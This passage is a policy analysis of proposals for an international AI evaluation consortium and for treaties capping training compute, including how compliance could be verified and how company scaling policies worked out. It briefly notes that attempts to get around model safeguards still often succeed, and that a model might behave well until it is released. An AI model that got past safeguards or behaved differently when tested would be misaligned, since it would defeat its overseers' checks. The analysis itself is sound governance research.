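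An evaluator could still fear losing future work over a harsh report. The paper proposes anonymous voting, so that the developer would not know who had voted to reject its system, but doubts that this would work. Evaluators would have to hide what they specialise in, which is difficult for organisations that publish research, and the people on both sides know one another too well. In a field of six organisations, a developer could probably guess who had voted against its system.

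The consortium could also limit the number of certificates for each type of risk. If it offered three certificates for biological risk and five organisations applied, they would have to compete on the quality of their tests. Panels of experts without conflicts of interest would choose the winners. According to the proposal, this competition should encourage better methods, but accreditation has a limit. A panel can check whether an evaluator runs a known test properly, but it cannot easily check whether the evaluator is trying hard to find a danger that nobody has thought of, which matters most at the frontier. A small number of certificates might also favour the established, well-connected organisations whose dominance the proposal criticises.

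The last safeguard is a fixed price for each type of evaluation. Evaluators could not undercut each other, and the consortium could raise the price for a neglected risk until an evaluator specialised in it. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to fix prices, and the proposal notes that in the United States this also applies to non-profit organisations. It suggests that regulators or developers might set the prices instead, or that the law might make an exception. Even with fixed prices, an evaluator that earns the same fee for two weeks of work as for eight could save money by doing less, and only the threat of losing its certificate would deter it.

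The consortium might still run short of trained people. It could bring in academics when too many frontier systems needed testing at once, though the proposal predicts that the high cost of compute will keep the number of such systems small.

### Two layers between governments and developers

The consortium would adapt the idea of a regulatory market, which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic first set out in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and cannot keep up with its pace. In their view, the industry's standard-setting organisations have more of the skill, but voters cannot hold them to account for choices about fairness or acceptable risk. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license several private regulators, and that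 companies be required to buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, but they are not supposed to compete on how well they protect the public, because a regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its licence.

The 2026 law journal version of their paper applies this to biological weapons. A government would set a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A group of experts would judge each licence applicant against a broad principle, roughly that its testing gives high confidence that a model will not help non-state groups make the most dangerous biological toxins. They would decide what counts as high confidence and replace the principle with more exact measures as they learned more.

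Political scientists call a body in this position a regulatory intermediary. In the model of Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal, a regulator (R) acts on its target (T) through an intermediary (I). Gruetzemacher and colleagues add a second intermediary, extending the chain from R–I–T to R–I1–I2–T, where governments are R, the consortium is I1, the evaluators are I2 and the developers are T. A government would require developers to pass evaluations by certified evaluators before release.

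The extra link is there to make a joint response possible. Competing private regulators have no particular reason to warn each other's clients, and none could persuade all the developers to pause. The paper argues that it is hard to see how a regulatory market could organise this response without a body like the consortium.

The change also weakens the market. Hadfield and Clark want companies to be able to choose and switch regulators, because this pushes regulators to improve their technology and cut costs. If the consortium assigns the evaluators, the only competition left is for certificates. This may matter little for frontier AI, since Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that a market is hard to sustain with only two or three companies to regulate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe both a market with accreditation for particular risks and a system in which evaluators must do whatever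 the consortium assigns, and they don't settle on one.

A harder problem is who sets the goals. Under the proposal, the consortium's first members would agree on standards by consensus, and regulators could then defer to those standards without a full bureaucratic review. Hadfield and Clark object to this kind of delegation when the standards involve contested values. They accept it for goals everyone shares, such as preventing steam boiler explosions, and preventing AI from helping a terrorist make a toxin is probably another. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues define societal-scale risks broadly, including economic harm, human rights violations and the effects of AI on work. People disagree about what counts as harm in these areas, so a government that let the consortium decide would be handing over a political choice.

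A regulatory market could work across borders without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators for facial recognition software and three countries with different ideas of fairness. Each country licenses the regulators it trusts, and a software company picks one that is licensed in the markets it wants to enter. The countries never have to agree on a common rule. The consortium would go further and offer common certificates, which would work only if governments accepted them. The consortium's proposers also consider a more formal alternative, an intergovernmental organisation that states would create by treaty or through the United Nations.

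### Existing bodies as models

Several organisations already do parts of the consortium's proposed job. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well its member countries oversee aviation. The countries belong to the body that inspects them, as AI developers would belong to the consortium. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams links groups that deal with computer attacks. The proposal praises it for adopting standards quickly when new threats appear, which AI evaluators would also have to do.

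The closest match to the proposed consortium is the Geosynthetic Institute, which deals with geotextiles, the fabrics that engineers bury in soil to strengthen or drain it. Its members include manufacturers, consulting firms, universities, testing laboratories and public bodies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers. It writes specifications and has separate branches for research, education, information, product certification and laboratory accreditation. The research branch investigates weaknesses in the field's knowledge, and the institute uses the results in its tests. Under the proposal, the consortium would do the same for evaluation methods that commercial laboratories neglect.

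Quality Assurance International certifies organic food and other organic products under the rules of the United States, Canada, Mexico, the European Union and others. It inspects farms and can withhold or withdraw its label. The consortium would likewise be one private body serving many governments with different rules, but it would certify evaluators and leave the inspections to them.

According to the paper, the comparison with organic food labels fails because a country can keep out falsely labelled food that its neighbour allows, whereas a dangerous AI system allowed in one country could harm people in all the others. The consortium would therefore need far more countries to take part than an organic label does, and more power than the right to withhold a label. The paper expresses the hope that other international AI organisations would join the consortium and provide some of that power.

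### Members, votes and money

Much about how the consortium would be governed remains undecided. Developers and evaluators both understand testing, so both would seem to qualify as members. But a developer with a vote could help write the standard its own model must meet. One suggestion is to limit active membership, which includes voting and helping to write standards, to organisations with no conflict of interest, and to let others join as passive members. If every evaluator with commercial ties to a developer were considered to have a conflict, though, few of the organisations that understand frontier models would have a vote.

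The proposal takes CERN as a model for decision-making. There, a high-level committee settles objectives and budgets, and the researchers control much of the daily work. Member states could fund the consortium, as they do CERN. Alternatively, evaluators could charge developers for tests and pass on part of the fees as dues. The industry would then pay for its own supervision, but the consortium would depend on the companies it was supposed to check. Government subsidies would avoid that dependence, but a government could threaten to cut them. The proposal also mentions a mixture of public and private funding and does not choose between these options.

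Under the proposal, the consortium would be international in its staff as well as its mandate. A national research programme may have to exclude foreigners or serve its government's ambitions, while a consortium could recruit experts from anywhere, including the poorer countries that discussions of new technology often leave out. It would also be as open as security allows. Since it would sometimes have to keep dangerous findings secret, it would explain its secrecy rules and let outside auditors check that it followed them.

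### How the consortium could fail

The paper spends several pages on how the consortium could go wrong. If developers or evaluators gained too much influence, it might become a lobbying group and use its access to policymakers on their behalf. To prevent this, the paper proposes a governing body that mixes policymakers, academics, and experts in AI and in specific risks. It acknowledges that such a body would be hard to staff, because these people can earn large salaries at AI companies, which the consortium might not be able to match.

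The consortium might also produce standards that nobody has to follow. This could happen if regulators ignored it, if other countries saw it as a Western project, or if its experts fell so far behind the companies that its standards no longer applied to the newest systems. The last risk looks especially serious, because the consortium can respond quickly only if its testers understand models that developers have barely finished building.

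Groups of companies that share patents have failed because firms saw too little reason to take part. AI developers might join a consortium of evaluators mainly to bend the rules in their favour, or to learn from others without contributing. Research consortia have collapsed when a dominant member left, so the proposal calls for more than one evaluator to cover each risk.

International organisations tend to die because of wars and economic crises, or because they grow little after they are founded. Some survive as what one scholar calls "zombies", which make no progress. This happens when their best staff leave or when member states use them as political instruments. The consortium proposal also acknowledges that a consortium might simply add another layer of communication and make coordination worse. It notes the view that governments should test AI systems themselves, which it attributes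 to a 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark, who had helped to devise regulatory markets.

The proposal is fairly flexible about institutional design. It treats coordination, and standards and emergency responses tied to testing, as more important than the consortium itself. A national consortium might be easier to set up and better able to enforce its decisions. An international commission modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would be simpler still, although the proposal argues that expert advice alone would probably not prevent the worst risks.

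### The plan and what came of it

The paper ends with a plan for setting up the consortium. The first steps would be to collect feedback from researchers, think tanks and possible members, study similar organisations further, and hold at least one workshop on the consortium's structure. A new team would then write a detailed proposal and raise money for it. Finally, the founders would choose a board and an executive team, and evaluators would join and begin work. The plan includes no dates and does not identify a funder.

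Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) began collecting feedback on their proposal, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, and were still revising the paper on 6 November 2023, four days after the Bletchley summit ended. They also condensed it for a workshop on socially responsible language modelling at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. There is no public sign of the later steps, which were a workshop for future members, funding and the consortium itself.

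Others have taken up parts of the idea. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws heavily on Hadfield and Clark and proposes competing private bodies that would develop standards, evaluations and audits for frontier companies. Government institutes in different countries have begun to compare methods, and UK AISI, which grew out of the Taskforce, has reported on practices and open questions from an international network of these institutes. One open question is whether a test should rest on an explicit theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm.

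## Whether a limit on computing power can be enforced and stay meaningful

The evaluators' consortium would need to measure training compute only to sort AI systems, but MAGIC's monopoly would depend on limiting it. In November 2023, Miotti and Wasil put that limit into legal language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The draft is short, but its wording is precise enough to test.

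### The terms of the draft treaty

Each member state would prohibit the civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above the moratorium threshold, which starts at 10^24 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between that threshold and the danger threshold, which starts at 10^21 FLOP, would have to show that they follow suitable safeguards. Miotti and Wasil suggest information security rules, numerical risk assessments, predictions of dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. A separate clause would prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they used.

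The members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The text describes both thresholds as imperfect proxies and states that dangerous systems will need less compute as methods improve. It has no voting rule for changing the thresholds. A future international agency could also adjust them, but members promise only to negotiate about creating it.

Monitoring would start with each state declaring how many advanced chips it has in large concentrations, and where. The reports would have to be good enough for inspectors to check the declared sites and detect secret ones, but the draft contains no inspection procedure. Members would negotiate in good faith towards a protocol that lets independent evaluators investigate on their territory. Each state would also rehearse an emergency plan for halting a training run before it crosses the moratorium threshold or immediately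 afterwards. States would report suspected violations to the UN Security Council.

The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. Two countries without an AI industry could therefore bring it into force without binding anyone who builds frontier models. A member could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The wording of this clause closely follows the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice.

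### Gaps in the text

The ban on possession and use would cover systems that companies had already built. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, some 20 times the cap. Once the United States had joined, it would have had to make OpenAI withdraw GPT-4 and delete it. Miotti and Wasil borrowed principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans possession but gave its members ten years to destroy their stocks. The draft treaty has no such timetable. Each time the members lowered the cap, they would also outlaw systems that had been legal until then.

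Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take a more practical approach in a later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. They count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and accept that people will go on using them because developers have published the weights of many. Their draft prohibits only further large-scale training of those models.

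*Taking control* makes MAGIC the one exception to the ban, but the 2023 treaty neither mentions nor exempts the consortium. The future agency would research highly powerful systems, and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI. Until then, its members would have to prohibit the possession of anything above the cap, including the GPT-4-sized models with which MAGIC was supposed to begin its work. A lawyer might argue that this duty binds states and not an international body on its own premises. A treaty meant to support a monopoly should include a sentence that settles the question.

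Miotti and Wasil's definition of FLOP leaves a technical gap because it counts only 32-bit operations, meaning arithmetic on numbers stored in 32 binary digits. Developers do most of their training with 16-bit numbers, and increasingly with 8-bit ones, because lower precision is faster and the rounding does little harm to the models. Read literally, the treaty would count few of the operations in a 16-bit training run. If regulators instead counted two 16-bit operations, or four 8-bit operations, as one 32-bit operation, developers could perform twice as many operations under the cap in 16-bit training and four times as many in 8-bit training.

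Scher and colleagues close this gap by counting the total number of operations in any format or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer who switches to 8-bit numbers gains nothing, because each operation still counts as one. A 32-bit operation counts as two.

Miotti and Wasil make a mistake in *Taking control* when they explain why they chose a threshold of 10^24. They write that if the threshold is too low, someone could develop AGI outside MAGIC, and that if it is too high, some safe development would be delayed. In fact, a higher threshold lets outsiders train larger models, and a lower one stops more harmless work. They repeat the mistake a paragraph later, and it is still in the 2025 revision. The rest of the paper makes the intended meaning clear enough, but a negotiator who took the sentences literally would raise the threshold to reduce the risk.

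Their evidence for setting the cap at 10^24 is loose. They cite a 1998 extrapolation by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected computers to match the brain's processing power in the 2020s, along with GPT-4's exam scores and forecasts by AI executives that AGI could arrive within a few years. These are reasons to want a cap soon, but not to choose 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. Scher and colleagues use the same figure and admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They set their cap somewhat below the level at which they expected training with 2025 methods to become dangerous.

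### What the thresholds mean in chips

The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. In training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another, so it is fair to assume that each sustains about 3.5 × 10^14. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about 33,000 days. A developer could finish in a month with 1,100 chips or in eight hours with 100,000.

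These figures depend on the precision of the arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and chips running at half their top speed, which comes to nearly 10^15 operations a second per chip. At that rate, about 390 chips would reach the cap in a month.

A training run of 10^24 FLOP is small by industry standards. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap. On the slower assumption, 100,000 H100s would need more than five months for it. A treaty that capped training at 10^24 FLOP would have forced the leading companies back to runs smaller than those of 2022, when OpenAI trained GPT-4.

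The danger threshold is a thousand times lower, and a single H100 chip would cross it in 33 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, or roughly $30,000 each, so a university department with one chip could have to give a regulator a risk assessment. Many narrow systems would stay below the threshold, but the duties also apply to people who use a larger system. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, 300 times the danger threshold, so every business that used it would have had to show that it was following the rules.

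The MIRI draft requires approval only above 10^22 FLOP. Sixteen H100s would take about one to three weeks to reach that threshold, depending on how fast they are assumed to run. Scher and colleagues chose it partly so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident.

### How fast the cap would have to fall

A cap in FLOP limits how much computation a developer can use on a model, but the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. The gains come from better algorithms and better training data, which researchers usually measure together as algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year, and Scher and colleagues rely on this estimate. To keep outsiders at the same level of ability, the members would have to divide the cap by three at every annual review, a 27-fold reduction over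 three years.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found a faster rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. They treated a model's position on this scale as the sum of a part that grows with the logarithm of its training compute and a part, called b, that represents the quality of its methods.

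To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the researchers compared models of different sizes built with the same methods. Across three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each, ability rose on average by 0.168 units each time the natural logarithm of compute rose by one. Among the most capable models, b, the part of ability that comes from methods, rose by about 0.297 units a year. A developer who wants the same ability a year later can therefore let the logarithm of compute fall by 0.297 divided by 0.168, or about 1.77, which cuts compute about sixfold. Among the models with the best methods, the reduction was ninefold a year.

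The table applies these rates to a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP, with each chip sustaining 3.5 × 10^14 operations a second.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after three years | Chips that would reach it in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP | 41 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP | 5 |
| 9 times | 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP | 1 or 2 |

If the treaty had taken effect in November 2023, its members would now be approaching their third annual review. If they lowered the cap sixfold each year, the third cut would leave it at 1/216 of its original level, and a group with five chips could break the law in a month. In under four years, the moratorium threshold would fall to the danger threshold's original level.

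These estimates are very uncertain. The plausible range for the central figure runs from one, meaning no improvement, to 50 times a year. At one, the cap would never have to move, while at 50 it would be so low after three years that a single chip could pass it in about six hours. Most of the doubt comes from the Llama 3.1 models, which implied a fall of 20 times a year, compared with four and five for the two older generations. The team could not explain the difference and trusted the Llama 3.1 result less. Four to six times a year is probably the best reading of their data.

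The fall might be slower under a treaty. Ho, Denain and colleagues assumed that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. If it improves faster in very large runs than in small ones, a low cap would need less adjustment than the table suggests. Researchers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, and a working moratorium would deny them the largest experiments. The published rates also come from years when companies spent more on compute each year.

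Still, some past advances were sudden jumps that an annual meeting would miss. The transformer, the model design behind modern chatbots, cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 7.2 in one step, according to an Epoch AI figure that Scher and colleagues cite. That is nearly two years of progress at the slower rate. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

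### Whether training compute still tracks ability

Governments began to regulate AI by training compute at about the time Miotti and Wasil were writing. An American executive order of October 2023 required companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the EU's AI Act set a threshold at 10^25. In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that such thresholds would probably fail because the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Smaller models kept overtaking larger ones, she wrote, and developers could improve a finished model in ways that its training compute would not reflect.

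Later models have borne out much of this. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. This was a fifth of GPT-4's total, yet R1 was much more capable. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, about as much as the best models had been gaining in a year.

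OpenAI achieved this largely by changing post-training, the stage after a model is pre-trained to predict text. In post-training, the model practises on problems and learns from its successes. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, learn in this way to work through a problem at length before answering. They also use much more compute on each answer, which a cap on training compute does not count. In the data of Ho, Denain and colleagues, all the models that moved the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models.

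The treaty's thresholds count the compute "required to develop" a system. A court could read that phrase as covering post-training, and could also read it as covering the compute that a larger model used to produce training examples for a smaller one. Such examples can make the smaller model far better than its own training run would suggest, which is why Ho, Denain and colleagues left models of this kind out of their efficiency estimate. Scher and colleagues address post-training more clearly, with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for additional training of any model that existed before their agreement.

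Supporters can accept most of this and still defend a cap. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledged the weakness but replied that every AI system needs computing power, whatever its design, while algorithms and data change. The Llama results support them on one point, since larger runs using the same recipe reliably produced better models. A cap would still hold back anyone using the best available methods. Epoch AI also expected the dip in OpenAI's training compute to be temporary.

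A cap on computing power cannot stop progress below it. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that with compute fixed, better methods alone would raise ability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). The most capable models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year as compute grew. On the central estimates, a permanent cap would roughly halve the speed of progress, and a developer with fixed compute would take about three and a half years to make the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

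The treaty allows two responses to this, and both have drawbacks. The members can keep lowering the cap, which brings more ordinary work under the ban each year and makes violations harder to find. Or they can add other tests, since the draft also permits states to regulate by benchmark scores or dangerous capabilities, and its ban on human-level AI applies at any scale. But a regulator can measure a model's abilities only once the model exists, and MAGIC was meant to avoid such late testing. The definition of human-level AI is also vague, covering any system that performs at human level on "a wide variety of intellectual tasks". Miotti and Wasil cite GPT-4's exam scores as evidence of human-level performance, so on a strict reading the treaty might have banned GPT-4 under this definition as well as under the cap.

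### What inspectors could detect

Hausenloy and colleagues thought that enforcing the limit inside each member state would need no new monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. Those records would help enforce it against a start-up that rents its chips, but they would be less useful against a company that owns its data centre and useless against a government that wants to hide a run.

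*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from the case of a dishonest government. This working paper, whose authors are mostly at RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews and had not been peer reviewed. It divides the inspector's job into four checks: that a data centre really did the work its owner declared, that this work obeyed the rules, that the chips did no other large job, and that no large data centre went undeclared. A government that wants to cheat will target the weakest check, so the whole system is about as reliable as that check.

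Large hidden data centres are the easiest to find, since they have a visible building, a heavy power supply and often press coverage. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues judged it would be to find sites of different sizes, and how long each site would need to reach 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate per chip.

| H100 chips at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How hard the site is to find |
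|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8 hours | easy |
| 10,000 | 3 days | probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 33 days | unclear |
| 100 | 11 months | quite difficult at this size or below |

A cap of 10^24 therefore falls just where the search becomes unreliable. A hidden cluster of a thousand chips could break it in a month, and after three years of reductions, 41 chips could do the same. By contrast, inspectors will know where the large sites are but may not know what the chips there are being used for. The MIRI draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport, but a site with 100,000 chips could finish an illegal run before they arrived, so Scher and colleagues want permanent on-site monitoring, with occasional visits only as a supplement.

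Suppose a company declares that its 10,000 chips spent March answering customers' questions with an approved model. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check. Inspectors could attach devices to the cables between the chips, copy the data, and see whether it matched the declared work. They could estimate how many operations the chips performed from the electricity they used. They would then rerun a sample of the declared jobs on a small cluster that both sides trusted. If the results matched but the jobs added up to only three weeks of work, the chips had been doing something else for the rest of the month.

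The chips' own system software could also keep a signed record of their work, and a security feature called secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. A related feature, Confidential Computing, lets an inspector run a test on a company's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of it, and the British AI Security Institute has tested this approach in a pilot with two willing partners, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues think existing chips are not secure enough for an agreement between governments that might try to cheat, and some states would also distrust the supplier.

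The methods closest to ready are older and rely on people. Baker and colleagues list protection and rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. A large training run needs many skilled workers, any of whom might talk. It is unclear how well this would work, because it depends on how many people know about the violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie. These methods would also be less effective against smaller runs.

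Most of the technical methods did not exist in usable form when Baker and colleagues wrote. Nobody had shown how to use the data sent between chips to confirm that a cluster had run only its declared work. Engineers still had to design tamper-proof server cases and suitable sensors, and to build the trusted clusters. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could evade the technical checks until substantial progress is made on these problems. Scher and colleagues repeat an estimate that an ideal version of security features built into chips would take two to five years, and that weaker versions could be ready in months. More than a year after that estimate appeared, they knew of no significant progress. They hope that engineers could modify chips already in use within one or two years, if inspectors knew where the chips were.

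In the meantime, inspectors could use a cruder measure and insist on slow connections between chips. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so the chips could still answer customers' questions but would be nearly useless for a large training run. Where inspectors could not be sure what the chips were doing, the MIRI draft would require the owner to switch them off.

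Baker and colleagues also consider only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, because checking anything smaller would require more precise methods and intrude on modest clusters and even consumer hardware. Two thousand H100s working for two months perform about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is already over the cap. Many illegal runs would thus be smaller than those their system aims to catch, and each reduction of the cap would add to them. They conclude that violations of a fixed compute limit probably can't be prevented indefinitely, as chips become more numerous and powerful and algorithms improve. They see verification as a way to watch the newest systems while governments prepare defences, before weaker actors can build the same thing.

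### A ban on research as well as training

Scher and colleagues accept that a cap cannot work for long by itself, so they propose a stricter agreement that would combine the 10^24 limit with control over nearly all AI chips and a ban on research that makes training more efficient. They reject a joint laboratory like MAGIC for now because they think nobody, including any international body, knows how to align advanced AI. A closely monitored international project could follow once the science had matured, perhaps after decades.

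The United States and China would run the system together at first, and either could veto a decision. Within 120 days, every member would have to find all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. An owner could leave a large data centre where it was, but would have to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues think registering new chips would be easier than finding old ones, because a few companies dominate the supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns.

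A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its code, give inspectors supervised access to its training data, and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. The run could use only methods on an official list, so an unfamiliar technique would be evidence of illegal research. The technical body could stop a run that showed worrying signs. By watching these medium-sized runs, it would also learn how fast efficiency was still improving.

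The research ban is the most intrusive part of the plan. It would cover methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips and ways to make them. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea but defend this one as a practical necessity. If efficiency kept tripling every year, they argue, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to train dangerous systems, and governments would have to either monitor them or give up the limit. They doubt such monitoring would be possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway.

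The argument is sound if the goal is to hold AI at its present level for decades. It is weaker as support for a temporary cap, since a government that wanted only five years might prefer to lower the threshold and accept some leakage. The ban is also unlikely to be complete, because inspectors can count chips, but a better training method can spread through conversation. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear weapons knowledge as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but far fewer people ever had that knowledge. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work, and that about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences.

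To check on them, the members would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in organisations that had previously worked on AI. MIRI's technical governance team returned to the problem in June 2026 with *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a paper for a workshop in Seoul. Like Hooker, the team expects progress to continue through data and algorithms if governments control only compute. The paper discusses how to check that researchers obey a ban but leaves open which research the ban should cover. That decision would determine how many of those 70,000 people could continue their present work.

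## Whether shared evaluation is enough without a ban

Better training methods gradually let developers build more capable models below any fixed compute limit, so governments would need to test the permitted models even under a moratorium. The evaluators' consortium would have to rely on such tests without a moratorium. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil give five reasons why such tests cannot deal with a risk of human extinction. They were criticising responsible scaling policies, the rules that AI companies write for themselves, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues built on those policies in their consortium proposal. They use Anthropic's safety levels to decide which systems need the most careful testing, and they regard ARC Evals' approach as a form of coordinated evaluation-based risk response, in which developers act jointly after a test finds a danger.

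### The burden of proof

Miotti and Wasil argue that under an RSP, a company may keep building larger systems until auditors have clear evidence that a model already has a dangerous ability. In other high-risk industries, companies have to show beforehand that the risk is acceptable. Miotti and Wasil say that waiting for evidence of danger defeats the purpose of the policy if the possible harm is extinction.

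The objection also applies to the consortium, though less strongly than to an RSP. A developer would have to apply before training, and each evaluator would recommend approving or rejecting the finished system, so a company could not carry on simply because nobody had objected. But the evaluators would test for dangers and a system would pass if they found none, so the developer would never have to explain why its system was safe.

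Gruetzemacher and colleagues could reply that the consortium would write the standards and could choose a stricter one. The safety case is a suitable method. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular setting. Several AI companies' policies already mention safety cases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned at Bletchley. The consortium could require a safety case for every frontier system and have its evaluators look for flaws in the argument.

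The consortium would then have to decide how strong the argument must be. Bengio and colleagues report that engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, and that computer scientists cannot yet do this for AI. If the consortium required that kind of proof, no frontier system would pass and the standard would amount to a ban. If it accepted an argument based mainly on tests that found no problems, the burden of proof would return to the testers. The dispute about the burden of proof is therefore largely about what companies may do while nobody can prove that a system is safe.

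### What became of the scaling policies

Miotti and Wasil also objected that RSPs had no oversight or enforcement. They pointed to a clause that let a company break its own policy if it believed a competitor was creating an unacceptable risk. The company itself would decide what counted as an emergency and which competitors were irresponsible.

Anthropic's later conduct supports this objection. In February 2026 the company replaced its policy with version 3.0, which relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor (February 2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In 2023 competitors' behaviour had been grounds for an exception, but now it limited the main commitment.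 Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who had built their testing process on the earlier policy, would now have to write their own obligation to stop.

Other companies adopted similar policies. Sixteen developers promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. These documents weaken another of Miotti and Wasil's objections, that RSPs contain no concrete commitments. They had complained that a company did not have to say whether it would pause or tell anyone if it discovered that its model could develop biological weapons. Under the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta must not release a model at its "high" level of risk and must stop development at "critical". OpenAI must halt further development at its Critical level until safeguards meet a set standard. The frameworks differ in how they define these levels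 and how often they require tests. Some provide for deleting a dangerous model, while others provide only for pausing work on it.

OpenAI had to apply its rule in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model was at that level for cyber-attacks. Two days later it began a limited release, with the most advanced cyber abilities restricted. The policy affected the company's conduct, which is more than Miotti and Wasil expected, but OpenAI both wrote the rule and decided when its safeguards were good enough.

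A consortium could correct that weakness, because outside evaluators would have tested the model and the safeguards. Bengio and colleagues found that outside checks on company frameworks remained limited, partly because there were no standardised external audits. They also cite a study that found companies kept some of their earlier voluntary commitments better than others. An agreement to pause together would also address Anthropic's worry about losing ground to competitors.

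The consortium would still need someone to enforce its decisions, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit, since a certificate matters only if a government forbids release without one or customers refuse to buy without one. Their plan's commitments are even vaguer than those in the company frameworks of 2025, because it doesn't specify what a joint response would include or how it would end. OpenAI's rule at least specifies a level of danger and a condition for resuming work. Developers could write a joint agreement that specifies both, and the consortium could decide whether they had met the condition.

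### Safeguards for a model that fails its test

In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know what safeguards it would need for systems at its safety level 4, which Miotti and Wasil equate with AGI. No company had a method that provably removed a dangerous ability from a model. Miotti and Wasil therefore argue that a test might correctly identify a dangerous system that no one knows how to make harmless.

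More evaluators would not solve this, but a joint pause could limit the damage. A company can leave a model switched off without understanding it, and if its competitors also stop, researchers gain time to look for a remedy. A pause works as long as the company has kept the model's weights secure. It offers much less protection against a model that behaves well until its release, or one whose weights the developer has already published.

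Companies have since made progress against misuse by customers. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and adding separate filters that check requests and answers. Bengio and colleagues report that attempts to get around safeguards succeed less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate.

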